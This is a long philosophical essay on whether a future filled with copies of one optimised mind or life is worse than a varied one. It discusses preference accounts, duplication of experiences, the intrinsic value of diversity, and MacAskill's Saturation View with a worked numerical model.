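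Suppose a person with friends, work and music has 100 strong wishes, of which 80 come true and 20 don't, for a net score of 60. She uses 1,000 units of energy a year, while a star-wisher, who scores 1, uses one unit. A million units a year can then support either 1,000 people like her, with a total score of 60,000, or a million star-wishers, with a total score of a million. The engineer doesn't need to make the star-wishers happy. They may not even have to be conscious, if the philosopher Andreas Mogensen is right. He argued in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that getting what one wants could matter even for a being that experiences nothing.

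The weak point is the assumption that a star-wisher's one wish is as strong as each of the person's. Shulman and Bostrom explain that the standard theory of choice measures the strength of a preference only against the same agent's other preferences. Doubling all the numbers that represent one agent's preferences doesn't change its choices, so the numbers for two different minds have no common scale. We could give every agent equal weight, but then a digital thermostat might count for as much as a person, which makes tiling easier still. Or we could give more weight to wishes that come with strong feelings and a complicated psychology. The star-wishers would then have to be more elaborate, and the adequate design that uses the fewest resources might be quite an interesting mind, though it would still be a single design.

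An engineer could also alter the people who already exist. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* first describes Ann, a teenager who longs to be a pop star but sings terribly. No lessons will help, so her parents do well to interest her in painting or sport. Zinke then imagines a "preference adjustment machine", which deletes every wish that hasn't come true and creates the strongest possible wishes for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, Ann will passionately want it to be even. She might protest that she doesn't want anyone to interfere with her wishes, but the machine can change that wish first. Such a machine could also make people in a universe of lawns long for lawns.

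### Better-informed wants, and wants about a whole life

Many defenders of preference accounts consider only what people would want if they knew the facts. This excludes the desire of someone who wants to eat a mushroom and doesn't know it is poisonous, but it doesn't exclude the grass-counter's desire. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, supposes that the man knows he could make great progress in some useful part of applied mathematics and still prefers to count grass.

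Parfit points out that Sidgwick considered an account of this kind and rejected it, concluding instead that a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. This excludes counting grass if there is no good reason to want to do it, but anyone who says so already has a view about which things are worth wanting, and is close to accepting an objective list. A defender could reply that real people who knew the facts would never want anything so strange. Parfit doubts that this is an adequate defence even for human beings, and it fails once someone can build a mind that does want such things.

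Some philosophers set other conditions, counting a want only if its owner also wants to have it, or only if it comes with dispositions to smile, feel joy and pay attention. Shulman and Bostrom think an engineer could probably design minds that meet all these conditions. Even if the minds had to want love, knowledge and achievement, the engineer could make them want versions that are easy to provide in virtual reality.

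Parfit himself suggests counting only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. Suppose someone injects you with an addictive drug. You then wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which is always available. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. Over fifty years you will fulfil about 18,000 strong desires, while one fairly mild wish, not to be an addict, goes unfulfilled. If we add up all your desires, the injection has made your life much better, which is hard to believe. If we count only global preferences, it has made your life worse, because you would rather not have become addicted and will go on regretting it.

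This gives Ann some protection from the machine but does little about the star-wishers. An addict has other concerns and can judge the addiction by them, whereas the engineer can give a star-wisher a settled preference for living exactly as it does. Parfit adds that we should consider what someone would have preferred in the other lives open to them, and go by the stronger preference where these conflict, but the engineer can also decide which preference is stronger. In any case, Parfit is asking what is best for one individual. Someone who accepts his answer and then adds up lives can still prefer a trillion star-wishers, all with the lives they globally prefer, to a few billion people with mixed feelings about theirs.

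### Counting only those who exist anyway

One can block the argument more directly by denying that we have any reason to create a want just to satisfy it. Shulman and Bostrom quote Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." If Narveson is right, nobody has a claim to be created, and if building the star-wishers would deprive existing people of their gardens, that is a good reason not to build them.

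The strict version of this view is hard to accept because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, it implies that we have no moral reason to reduce the harm that climate change will do to future generations. This is especially awkward for anyone asking what would make the far future good, since almost everyone who will live in it doesn't exist yet. A weaker version gives existing people extra weight without ignoring everybody else, but enough star-wishers would still outweigh them. If each of ten billion existing people counts a thousand times as much as a star-wisher, ten trillion star-wishers are enough to match them.

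The restriction could apply to wants instead of people. Creating a want and satisfying it would then add no value, even for someone who already exists. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses Arneson's example of a pill that replaces a man's attachments with others that will go better. The pill doesn't deceive him, and his life will seem better to him by every general measure. If only the wants he already has count, he has good reason to refuse the pill.

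Zinke objects that a preference utilitarian can't justify favouring the wants people already have. If only total satisfaction counts, it doesn't matter which wants are satisfied, and the obvious reasons for favouring existing ones, such as autonomy, appeal to a different value. This seems correct, though someone who cares about autonomy may be glad to add it as a second value. Favouring existing wants also protects them only temporarily, because once somebody has created a galaxy of minds that want to count blades of grass, those minds' wants are existing wants too.

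### Wanting the world to contain gardens

Many people want there to be gardens, art and a varied future even if they won't live to see them. Their wishes may still count after they die, like those of the woman who laid out the last man's garden.

Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger does recover, but they never meet again. On an unrestricted preference account, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible. He considers a narrower theory that counts only preferences about one's own life. On this theory, if a man tried hard to be a good parent but his mistakes ruined his children's lives, his own life went worse, even if he never found out. Parfit argues that it then makes no difference if the man died before things went wrong, since death only ensures that he won't find out. So the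 woman has a stake in the survival of the last man's garden if she spent forty years on it, but someone who merely likes the thought of gardens in the year 10,000 does not.

The unrestricted account covers both, but it has stranger results. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen describes a choice between two worlds. In one, living beings have the pleasant experiences they wanted. The other has no living beings, but it contains what its dead inhabitants had wanted it to contain. On this account, the empty world is better if the dead wanted those things strongly enough. He finds this counterintuitive, but sees no easy way to avoid it. We could count only wants whose fulfilment gives somebody pleasure, but then my wish for the rhino to survive wouldn't count if the last rhino died without my hearing of it.

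Even if we accept that gardens in an empty world have value because people now dead wanted them, that value is limited. If ten billion people each wanted a galaxy of gardens, there are ten billion wishes to satisfy, and the total doesn't grow when the machines plant another trillion gardens that nobody asked for. The star-wishers' total, by contrast, grows with every new mind.

A different kind of preference account avoids this limit. In *Value Based on Preferences*, Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) disagree about what has value when people get what they want. According to McNaughton and Garrard (1996), Österberg thinks the value lies in satisfying the preference, while Rabinowicz thinks it lies in the thing preferred. So if we want a garden to exist, Rabinowicz holds that the garden itself is valuable, whereas for Österberg it is one way of satisfying somebody, and a fourteenth star would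 do as well. Van Roojen (1996) explains that, on the version Rabinowicz defends, our actual preferences settle what is valuable even in situations where nobody has them. If so, a universe of contented star-wishers could be a poor one, because we who are judging it want something else.

This is the result a lover of gardens wants, but van Roojen sees no good reason to favour actual people in this way. Suppose we remove the effects of ignorance and bad reasoning from everyone's preferences. If actual and merely possible people then agree, we don't need to favour the actual ones. If they still disagree, he thinks we should conclude that value is relative to whoever is judging. The star-wishers could also use the same theory to conclude that our gardens are worthless.

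### Attachment to what already exists

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler welcomes the fact that our concern for the future starts from our existing attachments. He thinks philosophers have relied too heavily on beneficence, and that these attachments give us strong reasons to want humanity to survive and flourish.

He distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. I may believe that many old rugs are valuable, but I value the one that has been in my family for generations. I would be upset if moths got into it, and I have reasons to look after it that I don't have for other rugs. We can't be attached in this way to things that have never existed. But we are attached to ongoing practices, and caring about a practice includes wanting it to continue. Someone who loves Sacred Harp singing has a reason to want people to keep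 singing it after she is dead. Since human practices keep changing, she can also want them to write songs she would never have thought of.

Greaves, in a review of the book, describes four kinds of reason in it:

- Reasons of interest arise because much of what we do, such as philosophy or medical research, would have less value if humanity were about to end.
- Reasons of love come from an attachment to humanity itself.
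- Reasons of valuation come from attachments to things like singing, dancing and friendship, which would disappear with us.
- Reasons of reciprocity arise because future people depend on us, while the value of our own activities depends on them.

Greaves's main criticism is that Scheffler describes how we care about future generations without showing that we should. Someone who asks why future generations matter is unlikely to be satisfied by hearing that we would be distressed if they came to harm, and may also ask why we should value beautiful singing after we are gone. Scheffler's reasons of interest look more independent, but if they are about making our own lives more worthwhile, she finds it grotesque to dwell on them when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler rejects that reading, but Greaves replies that his reasons of interest then add nothing to love and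 valuation, or to the ordinary view that future people matter. She thinks we care about future people because we recognise that they matter.

Greaves's criticism is strong if Scheffler's account is meant to answer someone who doesn't care. It is weaker against people who already love singing, since they may not think they need a further reason. On the broadly utilitarian account that Greaves prefers, we should promote the welfare of future people, and if star-wishers have the most welfare per unit of energy, that account gives us no reason to keep the singing. Scheffler's account does provide a reason to keep it, and to prefer a living tradition to a recording on a loop, but only for people who are attached to singing. And one flourishing civilisation might be enough to keep every practice we love alive, which would leave billions of galaxies for something else.

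### Preferring variety without further argument

Some people think Scheffler's kind of explanation is unnecessary. On this view, if a future of one happy hour on repeat seems awful to you, you are entitled not to want it, even if everyone living in it would approve. Choosing between distant futures is then partly a matter of taste, and a taste for variety needs no deeper justification than any other taste.

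This position is consistent, and Greaves's question is no objection to it, because the position makes no claim about what anyone should value. For the same reason, it can't show that a hedonist who wants hedonium is mistaken. It explains why someone may hope for a varied future, or work for one, without implying that a varied future is better.

Our tastes can also mislead us when we don't understand what we are looking at. *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures* describes a thought experiment in which we watch videos from two distant futures. In one, alien AIs replaced humanity early on. In the other, humans have spent a million years growing into creatures the size of galaxies. Both would probably strike us as meaningless. To judge either properly, we might have to work through the decisions that led to it, hear the arguments for each decision,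 and become clever enough to follow them, which could take a million years.

The essay argues that we still have good reason to prefer the human future. If people develop thoughtfully, they will come to see the worth of projects that we can't yet appreciate, and will drop the ones that turn out to be hollow. We have no similar reason to expect this of the aliens. The essay does not claim that every future reached by reasonable steps must be good, and it allows that even a much wiser observer might think the human future had gone badly wrong.

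This is a good reason to distrust a quick verdict on a future we don't understand. It doesn't help the star-wishers, because we know exactly what they want and why. (The essay also calls a universe tiled with happy present-day humans much worse than one with a wild variety of descendants.) The argument doesn't support a pure preference account either, because it assumes that thoughtful people get better at seeing what is worthwhile. If their wants merely changed, Zinke's machine would do as well as a million years of reflection.

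### Whose wants

On a preference account, gardens and art contribute to the value of the future to the extent that people want them. Many people alive now want beauty for its own sake and hope it will outlast them, so their preferences give it considerable importance. But a civilisation that designs minds also decides what most of its members will want. Music will matter enormously if it builds a trillion music lovers, but if it builds star-wishers instead, the same theory gives no grounds to think anything has gone wrong. The theory could avoid this by giving priority to our wants, but the star-wishers could claim the same priority for theirs.

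Parfit ends with a view that would prevent this. Perhaps neither getting what we want nor being aware of beauty has much value alone, and what is good for someone is to be aware of beauty, or to have knowledge or mutual love, while strongly wanting it. The grass-counter would then benefit little from his lawns, as would a bored visitor from even the finest garden. Accepting this view means giving up a pure preference account, because it requires some things to be worth wanting whatever anyone wants. But it makes beauty part of what is good for people, and engineering their tastes would not change that.

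The engineer could still easily meet this requirement by designing one mind that passionately loves a small courtyard of moss and stones, giving it a courtyard that deserves that love, and copying both a trillion times.

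## Identical copies of a masterpiece

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz would probably have thought a trillion identical courtyards a poor use of a universe. His *Theodicy* (1710) responds to Pierre Bayle's argument that a God who loved virtue would have made a world without vice. Leibniz replied that virtue is the noblest quality of created things but not the only good one, so a world containing only rational creatures would have less good in it than ours. He wrote that multiplying one thing alone is "superfluity, and poverty too", and compared it to having a library of a thousand well-bound Virgils or eating nothing but partridges.

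Thomas Aquinas had made a similar point in the thirteenth century, in a passage that First Things' *Thomas Affirms Difference* quotes in English. An angel is better than a stone, but it doesn't follow that two angels are better than an angel and a stone, because two natures are better than one. He gives his reasons in the *Summa contra Gentiles*, translated as *Of God and His Creatures*. God made the world to resemble him, and no single kind of creature could resemble him well. A new species therefore adds more to the goodness of the universe than further individuals of an old one. (The second angel may still add something.)

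The historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy called the tradition behind these remarks the principle of plenitude. In *The Great Chain of Being*, he traces it to Plato's *Timaeus*, where a perfectly good creator envies nothing and so makes every possible kind of living thing. Lovejoy uses the name for the claim that every real possibility comes about and also for the claim that a world is better the more things it contains, but only the second claim is relevant to copies.

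Taken literally, that claim implies that a world with smallpox is better than one without it. Leibniz partly accepted this, since he used variety to explain why God permits vice, but he also wanted order. As Strickland's *The Perfection of Things* explains, he thought the best world had the simplest laws and the richest phenomena.

Anyone who doesn't believe in such a creator needs another reason to value variety. Leibniz's library suggests one, which is that a reader with one copy of Virgil has no use for a second. But a thousand copies in a thousand towns would be good, so the waste seems to come from giving them all to the same reader.

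### What a second David lacks

A marble copy of Michelangelo's *David* stands in the square in Florence where the original used to stand. It isn't perfect, but suppose a machine made one that matched the original atom for atom. Most people would still think this new copy was worth much less than the original.

People who think extra copies of a masterpiece add little value may be thinking of rarity. In *Optimism, Repetition, and Hopes for the Size of the Cosmos*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) observes that one *Mona Lisa* is extremely valuable, but if there were a billion, presumably none would be worth much. He wonders whether this is only "market thinking", the habit of valuing things by what we would pay for them when they are scarce. If rarity is the only reason, it probably is. A collector who owns both surviving copies of a stamp might make money by burning one without making the world better.

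The copy also lacks the original's history, because Michelangelo never touched it. Matthes (2013), in *Engaging with the Past*, argues that historical objects are worth valuing because they connect us with the past, not because they are irreplaceable, since many aren't. This explains why an original is worth more than a replica, but not why two originals would be worth less than twice as much as one. If Michelangelo had carved two identical Davids, both would connect us with him, yet the second would seem to add less than the first. In a tiled future there may also be no original, because the same machines make every courtyard.

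We may instead value what Michelangelo achieved, which the copying machine doesn't repeat. In *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, Heyd (2010) considers whether species deserve protection as achievements of evolution. He replies that an achievement takes intentional effort, and that we respect it as part of respecting whoever made the effort. On this view, a replica is only a record of Michelangelo's achievement. But a civilisation that can copy minds could also make a trillion copies of Michelangelo and have each struggle to carve his own block of marble. Each copy would achieve as much as the original did, unless an achievement has to be new to the world and not just to the person who manages it.

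The explanation that best fits both the replica and the second original is that the first *David* gave people an experience they couldn't have had before, while the next one gives them nothing new. It can still let more people have the old experience, and a perfect *David* in Nairobi would mean a great deal to people who will never visit Florence. Statues seem to lose value through repetition because they are a way of having experiences, so another copy adds little unless it gives more people access to them.

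Unlike the statue, an experience is not a means of access to something else. If it is good in itself, the statue example gives little reason to think that having the same experience again in another mind is worth any less.

### Two brains in the same state

One could resist this conclusion by denying that there would be a second experience. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. This question is separate from how many people there are, since one person might have two identical experiences at once, or two people might share a single experience.

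Bostrom argues for Duplication mainly by showing what Unification would imply. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so a hedonist has no reason to object. Likewise, torturing a man would cause no additional pain if his resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. It might well, because the universe may be infinite, and random processes in an infinite universe would produce every possible human brain state. In that case, nothing we did could add any pain or pleasure to the world. Bostrom thinks it much more plausible that we can still affect what experiences there are.

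He also argues that Unification would undermine evidence from measurement. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a large enough universe, some observers will mistakenly measure 3.1, but they will be rare, so our reading of 2.7 is evidence that the true figure is close to that. If Unification were true, each possible experience of reading a thermometer would occur exactly once, however many brains had it. Mistaken readings would then be as common as correct ones, so our own reading would not be evidence of the true temperature.

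Unification also makes experience depend on very distant events. Your brain might start producing experiences of its own at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop two minutes later.

Bostrom found only one defender of Unification, Arnold Zuboff, who imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps their parts piece by piece until each brain is made entirely of the other's original matter. If you were one of the brains, you would end up at the other end of the table without crossing it at any particular moment. Zuboff concluded that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom answers that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that there can be one experience at each end of the table throughout the operation.

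His case for Duplication is strong, but it concerns only the number of experiences. The second might still be worth less than the first, as the second *David* seems to be. The example of pain makes this hard to believe, though, as it did in the case of the woman who relived an hour of agony.

Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines splitting every wire in such a computer lengthwise with a thin sheet of insulation. The current flows as before, but the two halves can now compute independently, and he argues that one mind becomes two at this point. If so, Duplication implies that a civilisation could double the pleasure in its hedonium by splitting the wires, without using more energy. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt either Duplication or the practice of adding up pleasures.

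### A different colour in the background

If Unification were true, a universe of perfectly uniform hedonium would contain only one unit's worth of pleasure, and a trillion exact copies of the best possible life would be no better than one. Critics of tiled futures might welcome this, because even a hedonist could then object to such futures.

The engineer could easily get round the objection by making each mind's experience slightly different. Suppose each mind sees one patch of colour on the left and another on the right while it enjoys its bliss. If it can tell a million colours apart, there are a trillion possible pairs, so a trillion minds can each see a different pair. Each mind now counts in full, which makes the future worth a trillion times as much as when they all saw the same pair. This change wouldn't satisfy anyone who found the original future monotonous.

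Unification therefore discounts copies in the wrong way. It implies that an exact copy adds no value and a near-copy adds as much as something completely new, whereas people who care about variety usually think near-copies add less too. To capture that, a theory has to measure how similar lives or experiences are, as the formal theory of variety in populations does.

### A universe on repeat

Schwitzgebel considers a cosmos that begins with a Big Bang, eventually collapses, and then repeats itself exactly. If one run is worth 100, two might be worth 200. If there is no point in repeating anything, two might be worth only 100. Their value might also fall somewhere in between, or even below 100 if repetition spoils the value of things happening only once.

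Schwitzgebel argues that the second run must add something. He imagines a goldfish with a thirty-second memory that swims round a ring-shaped pool every two minutes, delighted each time to meet the same reeds and stones. Every circuit is identical. He thinks that if we stopped the fish and explained the situation, it would still want to go round again, and we would harm it by preventing this. He allows that the first circuit may be special and that later ones may slightly reduce its value, as long as they add more than they take away.

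Like the case of the woman reliving one evening, the goldfish example shows that repetition can be good for someone who already exists and wants to go on. It is less clear that it shows anything about the cosmos, because when a universe ends and no copy follows, the lack of a copy doesn't interrupt anyone's experience. A closer comparison would be building a second pool with an identical goldfish in it, and people who doubt the value of copies will doubt the value of the second goldfish.

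Schwitzgebel asks whether we should hope that the cosmos is infinite. If it is, duplicates of the Earth may recur forever, and he concludes that they would make its total value infinite, provided the value each one adds doesn't shrink towards zero. People who think that exact repeats add nothing face a version of Bostrom's problem. In an infinite cosmos where everything possible has a duplicate somewhere, all our good deeds are repeats, so by their standard we have never made the world better. They could reply that only nearby repeats matter, but it is hard to see why distance should make a difference.

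### Twelve gardens

Even if a copy has some value, something different might have more. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute study, Baum and Owe (2022) ask whether diversity is good in itself. They start from Andrew Stirling's 2007 definition of diversity, which has three components. Variety is the number of kinds of thing, balance is how evenly things are spread among the kinds, and disparity is how much the kinds differ.

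Suppose a civilisation has room for twelve gardens. Twelve moss courtyards have no diversity. Replacing one with a cactus garden adds a second kind, and having six of each improves the balance. Six moss courtyards and six fern courtyards are just as balanced, but they look much alike, so the disparity is low.

To compare all these plans, we need to combine the components. A simple way is to pick one of the twelve gardens at random, pick again from all twelve, and calculate how different the two picks will be on average. Suppose a moss courtyard and a fern courtyard differ by 2, and a cactus garden differs from either by 9. With six moss and six cactus gardens, the two picks are of different kinds half the time, so the average difference is 4.5.

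| Twelve gardens | Number of kinds | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| 12 moss | 1 | 0 |
| 6 moss, 6 fern | 2 | 1.0 |
| 11 moss, 1 cactus | 2 | 1.4 |
| 4 moss, 4 fern, 4 cactus | 3 | 4.4 |
| 6 moss, 6 cactus | 2 | 4.5 |

Adding ferns to the moss and cactus gardens slightly lowers the score, even though it adds a kind of garden. Someone who mainly counts kinds would reverse the order of the last two rows. Baum and Owe aren't sure that balance always helps. In a set of a hundred objects, they would prefer 80 to 90 kinds, some more common than others, to one of each, because that would make a uniform pattern.

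Heyd thinks there is no neutral way to settle such questions. One supermarket may stock more kinds of soup, while another stocks more brands of fewer kinds, and which has more variety depends on what shoppers want. He concludes that we can't measure diversity without first deciding which differences matter, so we can't use diversity to decide what matters. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to maximise diversity, but it is less helpful to someone defending twelve moss courtyards, because they come last on any of these measures.

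### A cup, a ball and a shoe

Baum and Owe test the value of diversity with a version of Moore's isolation test. In it, the universe is about to be destroyed, and only a small space capsule will survive. Humanity can put three cups in the capsule, or a cup, a ball and a shoe. Baum and Owe would choose the mixture, although no one will ever see it.

They recognise that we might care about these objects as the last relics of humanity. (Heyd describes a similar "archival motive", the wish to keep a record of whatever has existed.) So they replace the objects with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, about which we know only that they differ from one another. They would still take one of each, and confidently conclude that diversity is sometimes good in itself.

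Using invented objects removes the connection with humanity, but it also makes variety a sensible hedge, since for all we know blarghs are worthless. A fairer test would compare, for example, three different sculptures that we know to be equally good with three copies of one of them.

Critics have also described cases in which diversity looks bad. For example, if nearly everyone in a population is healthy, more sick people would make the population more diverse. Baum and Owe answer that this is diversity in the amount of something good, whereas people who value diversity usually mean diversity in kinds of things. They are less sure about pain, but tentatively think that if three people in the capsule had to be in agony, it would be better for all three to have the same kind.

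Their last example is a genie who will arrange the whole cosmos in the best possible way. Filling it with copies of whatever contains the most wellbeing would leave little diversity. One of the two authors would use diversity only to break ties, and the other would give up a little wellbeing for it, but not much. A civilisation that followed the first author would vary the colours in its blissful minds, but nothing else, if this didn't reduce wellbeing.

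### Useful, or good in itself

Many people who praise diversity value it for its effects. John Stuart Mill thought it had saved Europe from stagnation. According to Heyd, Joseph Raz holds that variety has no value in itself and matters because people need worthwhile options to choose from, while Bhikhu Parekh thinks that other cultures help us see the limits of our own. Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen make a similar case for moral diversity. A society in which people care about different things can cure cancer, help the homeless and protest against unjust governments. Someone with unusual views may also turn out to be right, as the first abolitionists were.

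Like the other uses of variety, these may have no value in a tiled future, where there may be nothing left to learn and nobody who wants other options.

Heyd accepts that people can value diversity for its own sake, out of curiosity or a love of beauty, but he doubts that it has value independent of people. He compares it to the treasures of the Louvre, which he thinks would be worth nothing in a world without human beings. He also points out that we don't mourn most extinct species, and that conservationists campaign for pandas and not for rats. This suggests that people value particular animals more than diversity. But someone can have a favourite animal and still want there to be many kinds, so it doesn't show that diversity has no value.

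Schwitzgebel defends the opposite view in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026). He asks us to imagine a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see or affect. He hopes it has life instead of bare rock, and reefs, forests and thinking beings instead of microbes alone. He also hopes those beings disagree about art and ethics. He thinks the beauty of a diverse planet doesn't fully explain this hope, because beauty requires at least an imagined spectator and he wants the planet to be diverse for its own sake. He admits that he has described this hope vividly but hasn't argued for it.

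Most of his steps change more than diversity. For example, a planet of reefs and forests has animals that can enjoy themselves, which a planet of microbes presumably lacks. Only the step from agreement to disagreement keeps the kinds of creature the same, and even that step may change more than diversity, because disagreement might be useful to them.

We can remove these complications by imagining two distant planets, equally good for everyone on them, whose inhabitants will never learn of each other. The second planet could be an exact copy of the first or completely different. Making it different wouldn't be useful to anyone on either planet, and if Heyd asks whom it would be better for, the answer is nobody. Someone who still hopes that the planets differ, and isn't just imagining how much they would enjoy visiting both, thinks that diversity is good in itself.

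## Varied excellent lives against copies of the best one

Hoping that two distant planets will differ leaves open how much welfare the difference is worth. To settle that, we need a rule that ranks whole populations and accounts for how alike their members are. William MacAskill and the philosopher Christian Tarsney have developed one, and MacAskill presented a first draft of it in April 2026 in Forethought's *The Saturation View*.

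MacAskill starts with two worlds of the same enormous size. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, and hardly any two people are much alike in body, character, interests or accomplishments. Some of the lives are slightly better than others. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives through the same history. MacAskill thinks Variety is the better world, but almost every existing theory of population ethics ranks Homogeneity higher. With fixed resources, almost all of them would also recommend copying whichever mind yields the most value for its cost. He calls this the monoculture problem. (If several designs tied for first place, the total view would be indifferent between copying one and mixing them, but it would never give up any welfare for the mixture.)

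### Two principles that favour the copies

Most theories imply this result because they satisfy two principles. According to Pareto, one world is better than another if both contain the same individuals and the first is better for at least one of them and worse for none. According to Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they contain the same number of individuals at each level of welfare, whoever those individuals are.

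Suppose that Variety has only four people, a botanist, a singer, a carpenter and a swimmer, whose welfare is 94, 96, 98 and 100.

1. Raise the first three to 100 without changing what kind of life each of them leads. Three people gain and nobody loses, so by Pareto the new world is better than Variety.
2. Compare this new world with one that contains four identical swimmers at 100. Both have four people at 100, so by Anonymity they are equally good.
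3. The world of four swimmers is therefore as good as a world that is better than Variety, so it is better than Variety too.

The same steps work for any number of people. Someone who prefers Variety can accept the first step, because the four people are just as different as before. They should reject the second, because it treats levels of welfare as the only relevant information about a world. MacAskill gives up that assumption but still holds that a world's value depends only on facts about the beings whose lives can go well or badly, including how alike those beings are.

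Pareto is also a problem without Anonymity. If the botanist, the singer and the carpenter could each have lived the swimmer's life, then the same four people could all have been at 100, and Pareto ranks that outcome above Variety. MacAskill therefore restricts both principles to comparisons where the kinds of life stay the same.

In *Value Holism*, Chappell (2011) argues that how much value a life adds to the world depends on which other lives there are. He points out that laughter is good in itself, but not at a funeral. He considers a "diversity principle", on which things count for less the less distinct they are, though he doesn't say which differences matter or how large the discount should be. To test the principle, he imagines a digital person who is about to split into a hundred successors. Ninety-five will have exactly the same future, and the other five will each have a different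 one. She can improve either the shared future or the five others. Choosing the five would show a strong commitment to the diversity principle, but Chappell admits that it is hard to have clear intuitions about this case.

*Replication Ethics* extends the discount from exact copies to near-copies, and gives a mathematical reason to expect near-copies in large populations. If the range of possible lives is limited in a certain way (technically, if it is "compact"), then however small a difference you choose, any large enough population must include two lives that differ by less than that.

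### From welfare to illumination

The Saturation View begins by sorting experiences into types, such as awe at a mountain or the warmth of an old friend's company. An experience's type does not include how much welfare it contains. Some types are closer together than others, so they form a kind of landscape.

Each good experience adds "intensity" to its own type, in proportion to its welfare, and some to similar types. A saturation function, φ, then converts the intensity at each point into "illumination". The function is concave, so each extra unit of intensity adds less illumination than the one before. Illumination at any point can approach 1 but never reach it. MacAskill compares the landscape to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lights, where each experience sends current to the lights above its own hue. The first few experiences of a hue make a visible difference, while the trillionth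 makes almost none.

The value of a world is

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s).

*s* stands for a type, and *I⁺(s)* is the intensity that good experiences produce at that type. To find it, we multiply the welfare of each good experience by a weight that falls from 1 to 0 as its type gets further from *s*, and add up the results. *I⁻(s)* is the corresponding intensity for bad experiences. *C(s)* is the most value that the type can contribute, and *μ* measures how much of the landscape each group of types takes up. In words, we work out how brightly the good experiences illuminate each type, multiply by the most value that type can contribute, and add up the results across the landscape. We then subtract the total for bad experiences, calculated the same way.

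Copies still have a lot of value on this view. In Forethought's replies to comments, MacAskill writes that a second blissful clone adds almost as much as the first, and that changing the colour of something in the background makes no real difference. The engineer who gives every mind its own pair of coloured patches therefore gains nothing. The patches would work perfectly if identical brains shared a single experience.

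For now, MacAskill treats the landscape's types and distances as mathematical structures that produce the rankings he wants, and he doesn't claim to have discovered the landscape. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that a landscape fitted to a theorist's intuitions will only reproduce them, and that nobody can map ways of living that nobody has tried. Following Mill, it argues that variety matters because people find out what is worth wanting by living differently. The objection to the landscape is fair, and is much like Heyd's complaint about counting soups. But the argument from Mill is about how we learn what is valuable, so it doesn't tell us how to rank two worlds whose inhabitants have learned equally much.

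### A model with nine types

MacAskill illustrates the view with a three-by-three grid of types. The eight outer cells hold experiences that are clearly good or clearly bad, and the central cell holds those that are barely good or bad. An experience in an outer cell spreads its intensity equally over that cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. An experience in the central cell affects only that cell. The saturation function is φ(x) = x/(x + 1), and each cell can contribute at most 1.

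Suppose a world contains 54 units of welfare, all in the middle cell of the top row. That cell has five neighbours, so six cells each get an intensity of 9. Since φ(9) is 0.9, the world is worth 6 × 0.9, or 5.4.

If half of the welfare moves to the middle cell of the bottom row, with total welfare unchanged, the top and bottom rows each get an intensity of 4.5. The middle row, which both types reach, gets 9. The six outer cells contribute about 0.82 each and the three in the middle row 0.9 each, which comes to about 7.6.

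| Welfare | Value of the world |
|---|---|
| 54 in the top type | 5.4 |
| 108 in the top type | 5.7 |
| Any amount in the top type | below 6 |
| 12 in the top type, 12 in the bottom type | 6.4 |
| 27 in the top type, 27 in the bottom type | 7.6 |
| 54 in the top type, 54 in the bottom type | 8.2 |
| Any amount in any types | below 9 |

If a world already has 54 units of the top type of bliss, adding 54 units of the bottom type creates ten times as much value as adding 54 more of the top type. Twenty-four units divided between the two types are worth more than any amount of either type alone.

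One quirk of the model, however, is that spreading 54 units evenly over all eight outer types makes the world very slightly less valuable than using only the top and bottom types, because the areas that the eight types illuminate overlap so much. Under the formula, value depends on how well the landscape is covered, and the number of types is only a rough guide to that. MacAskill suggests that in the full theory each experience should reach only a tiny part of the landscape, so that neither two types nor even a trillion could cover it.

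The ceiling also limits how much a gamble can be worth. On the total view, there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, so a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than any certain good. In the nine-cell model, no outcome is worth more than 9. A world certain to be worth 5.4 is therefore better than any gamble with less than a 60 per cent chance of something better and otherwise nothing. MacAskill counts this as a major advantage.

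### Where barely good lives run out

He also thinks the view avoids Parfit's repugnant conclusion. The best-known argument for that conclusion starts with a world of excellent lives and changes it twice. First, we make everyone slightly better off and add an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Then we equalize everyone's welfare while raising the average. Each change seems to be an improvement, but by the end everyone's life is barely worth living.

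MacAskill accepts each kind of change as an improvement if the types stay the same. In the nine-cell model, the second change can't keep them the same, because barely good experiences exist only in the central cell. Any number of these experiences is worth less than 1 in total. A world with a great deal of welfare in all eight outer types is worth nearly 9, and levelling it down would leave the outer cells empty and reduce its value to less than 1.

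This argument depends on the assumption that barely good experiences, in any number and any arrangement, can't produce as much value as better ones can. MacAskill calls this low-welfare confinement. One of his two defences is that the landscape includes only variety worth having, and that our dislike of the repugnant conclusion is evidence that barely good experiences offer little such variety. This reasoning is legitimate if we are looking for a consistent set of moral beliefs, but it assumes what the theory was supposed to explain.

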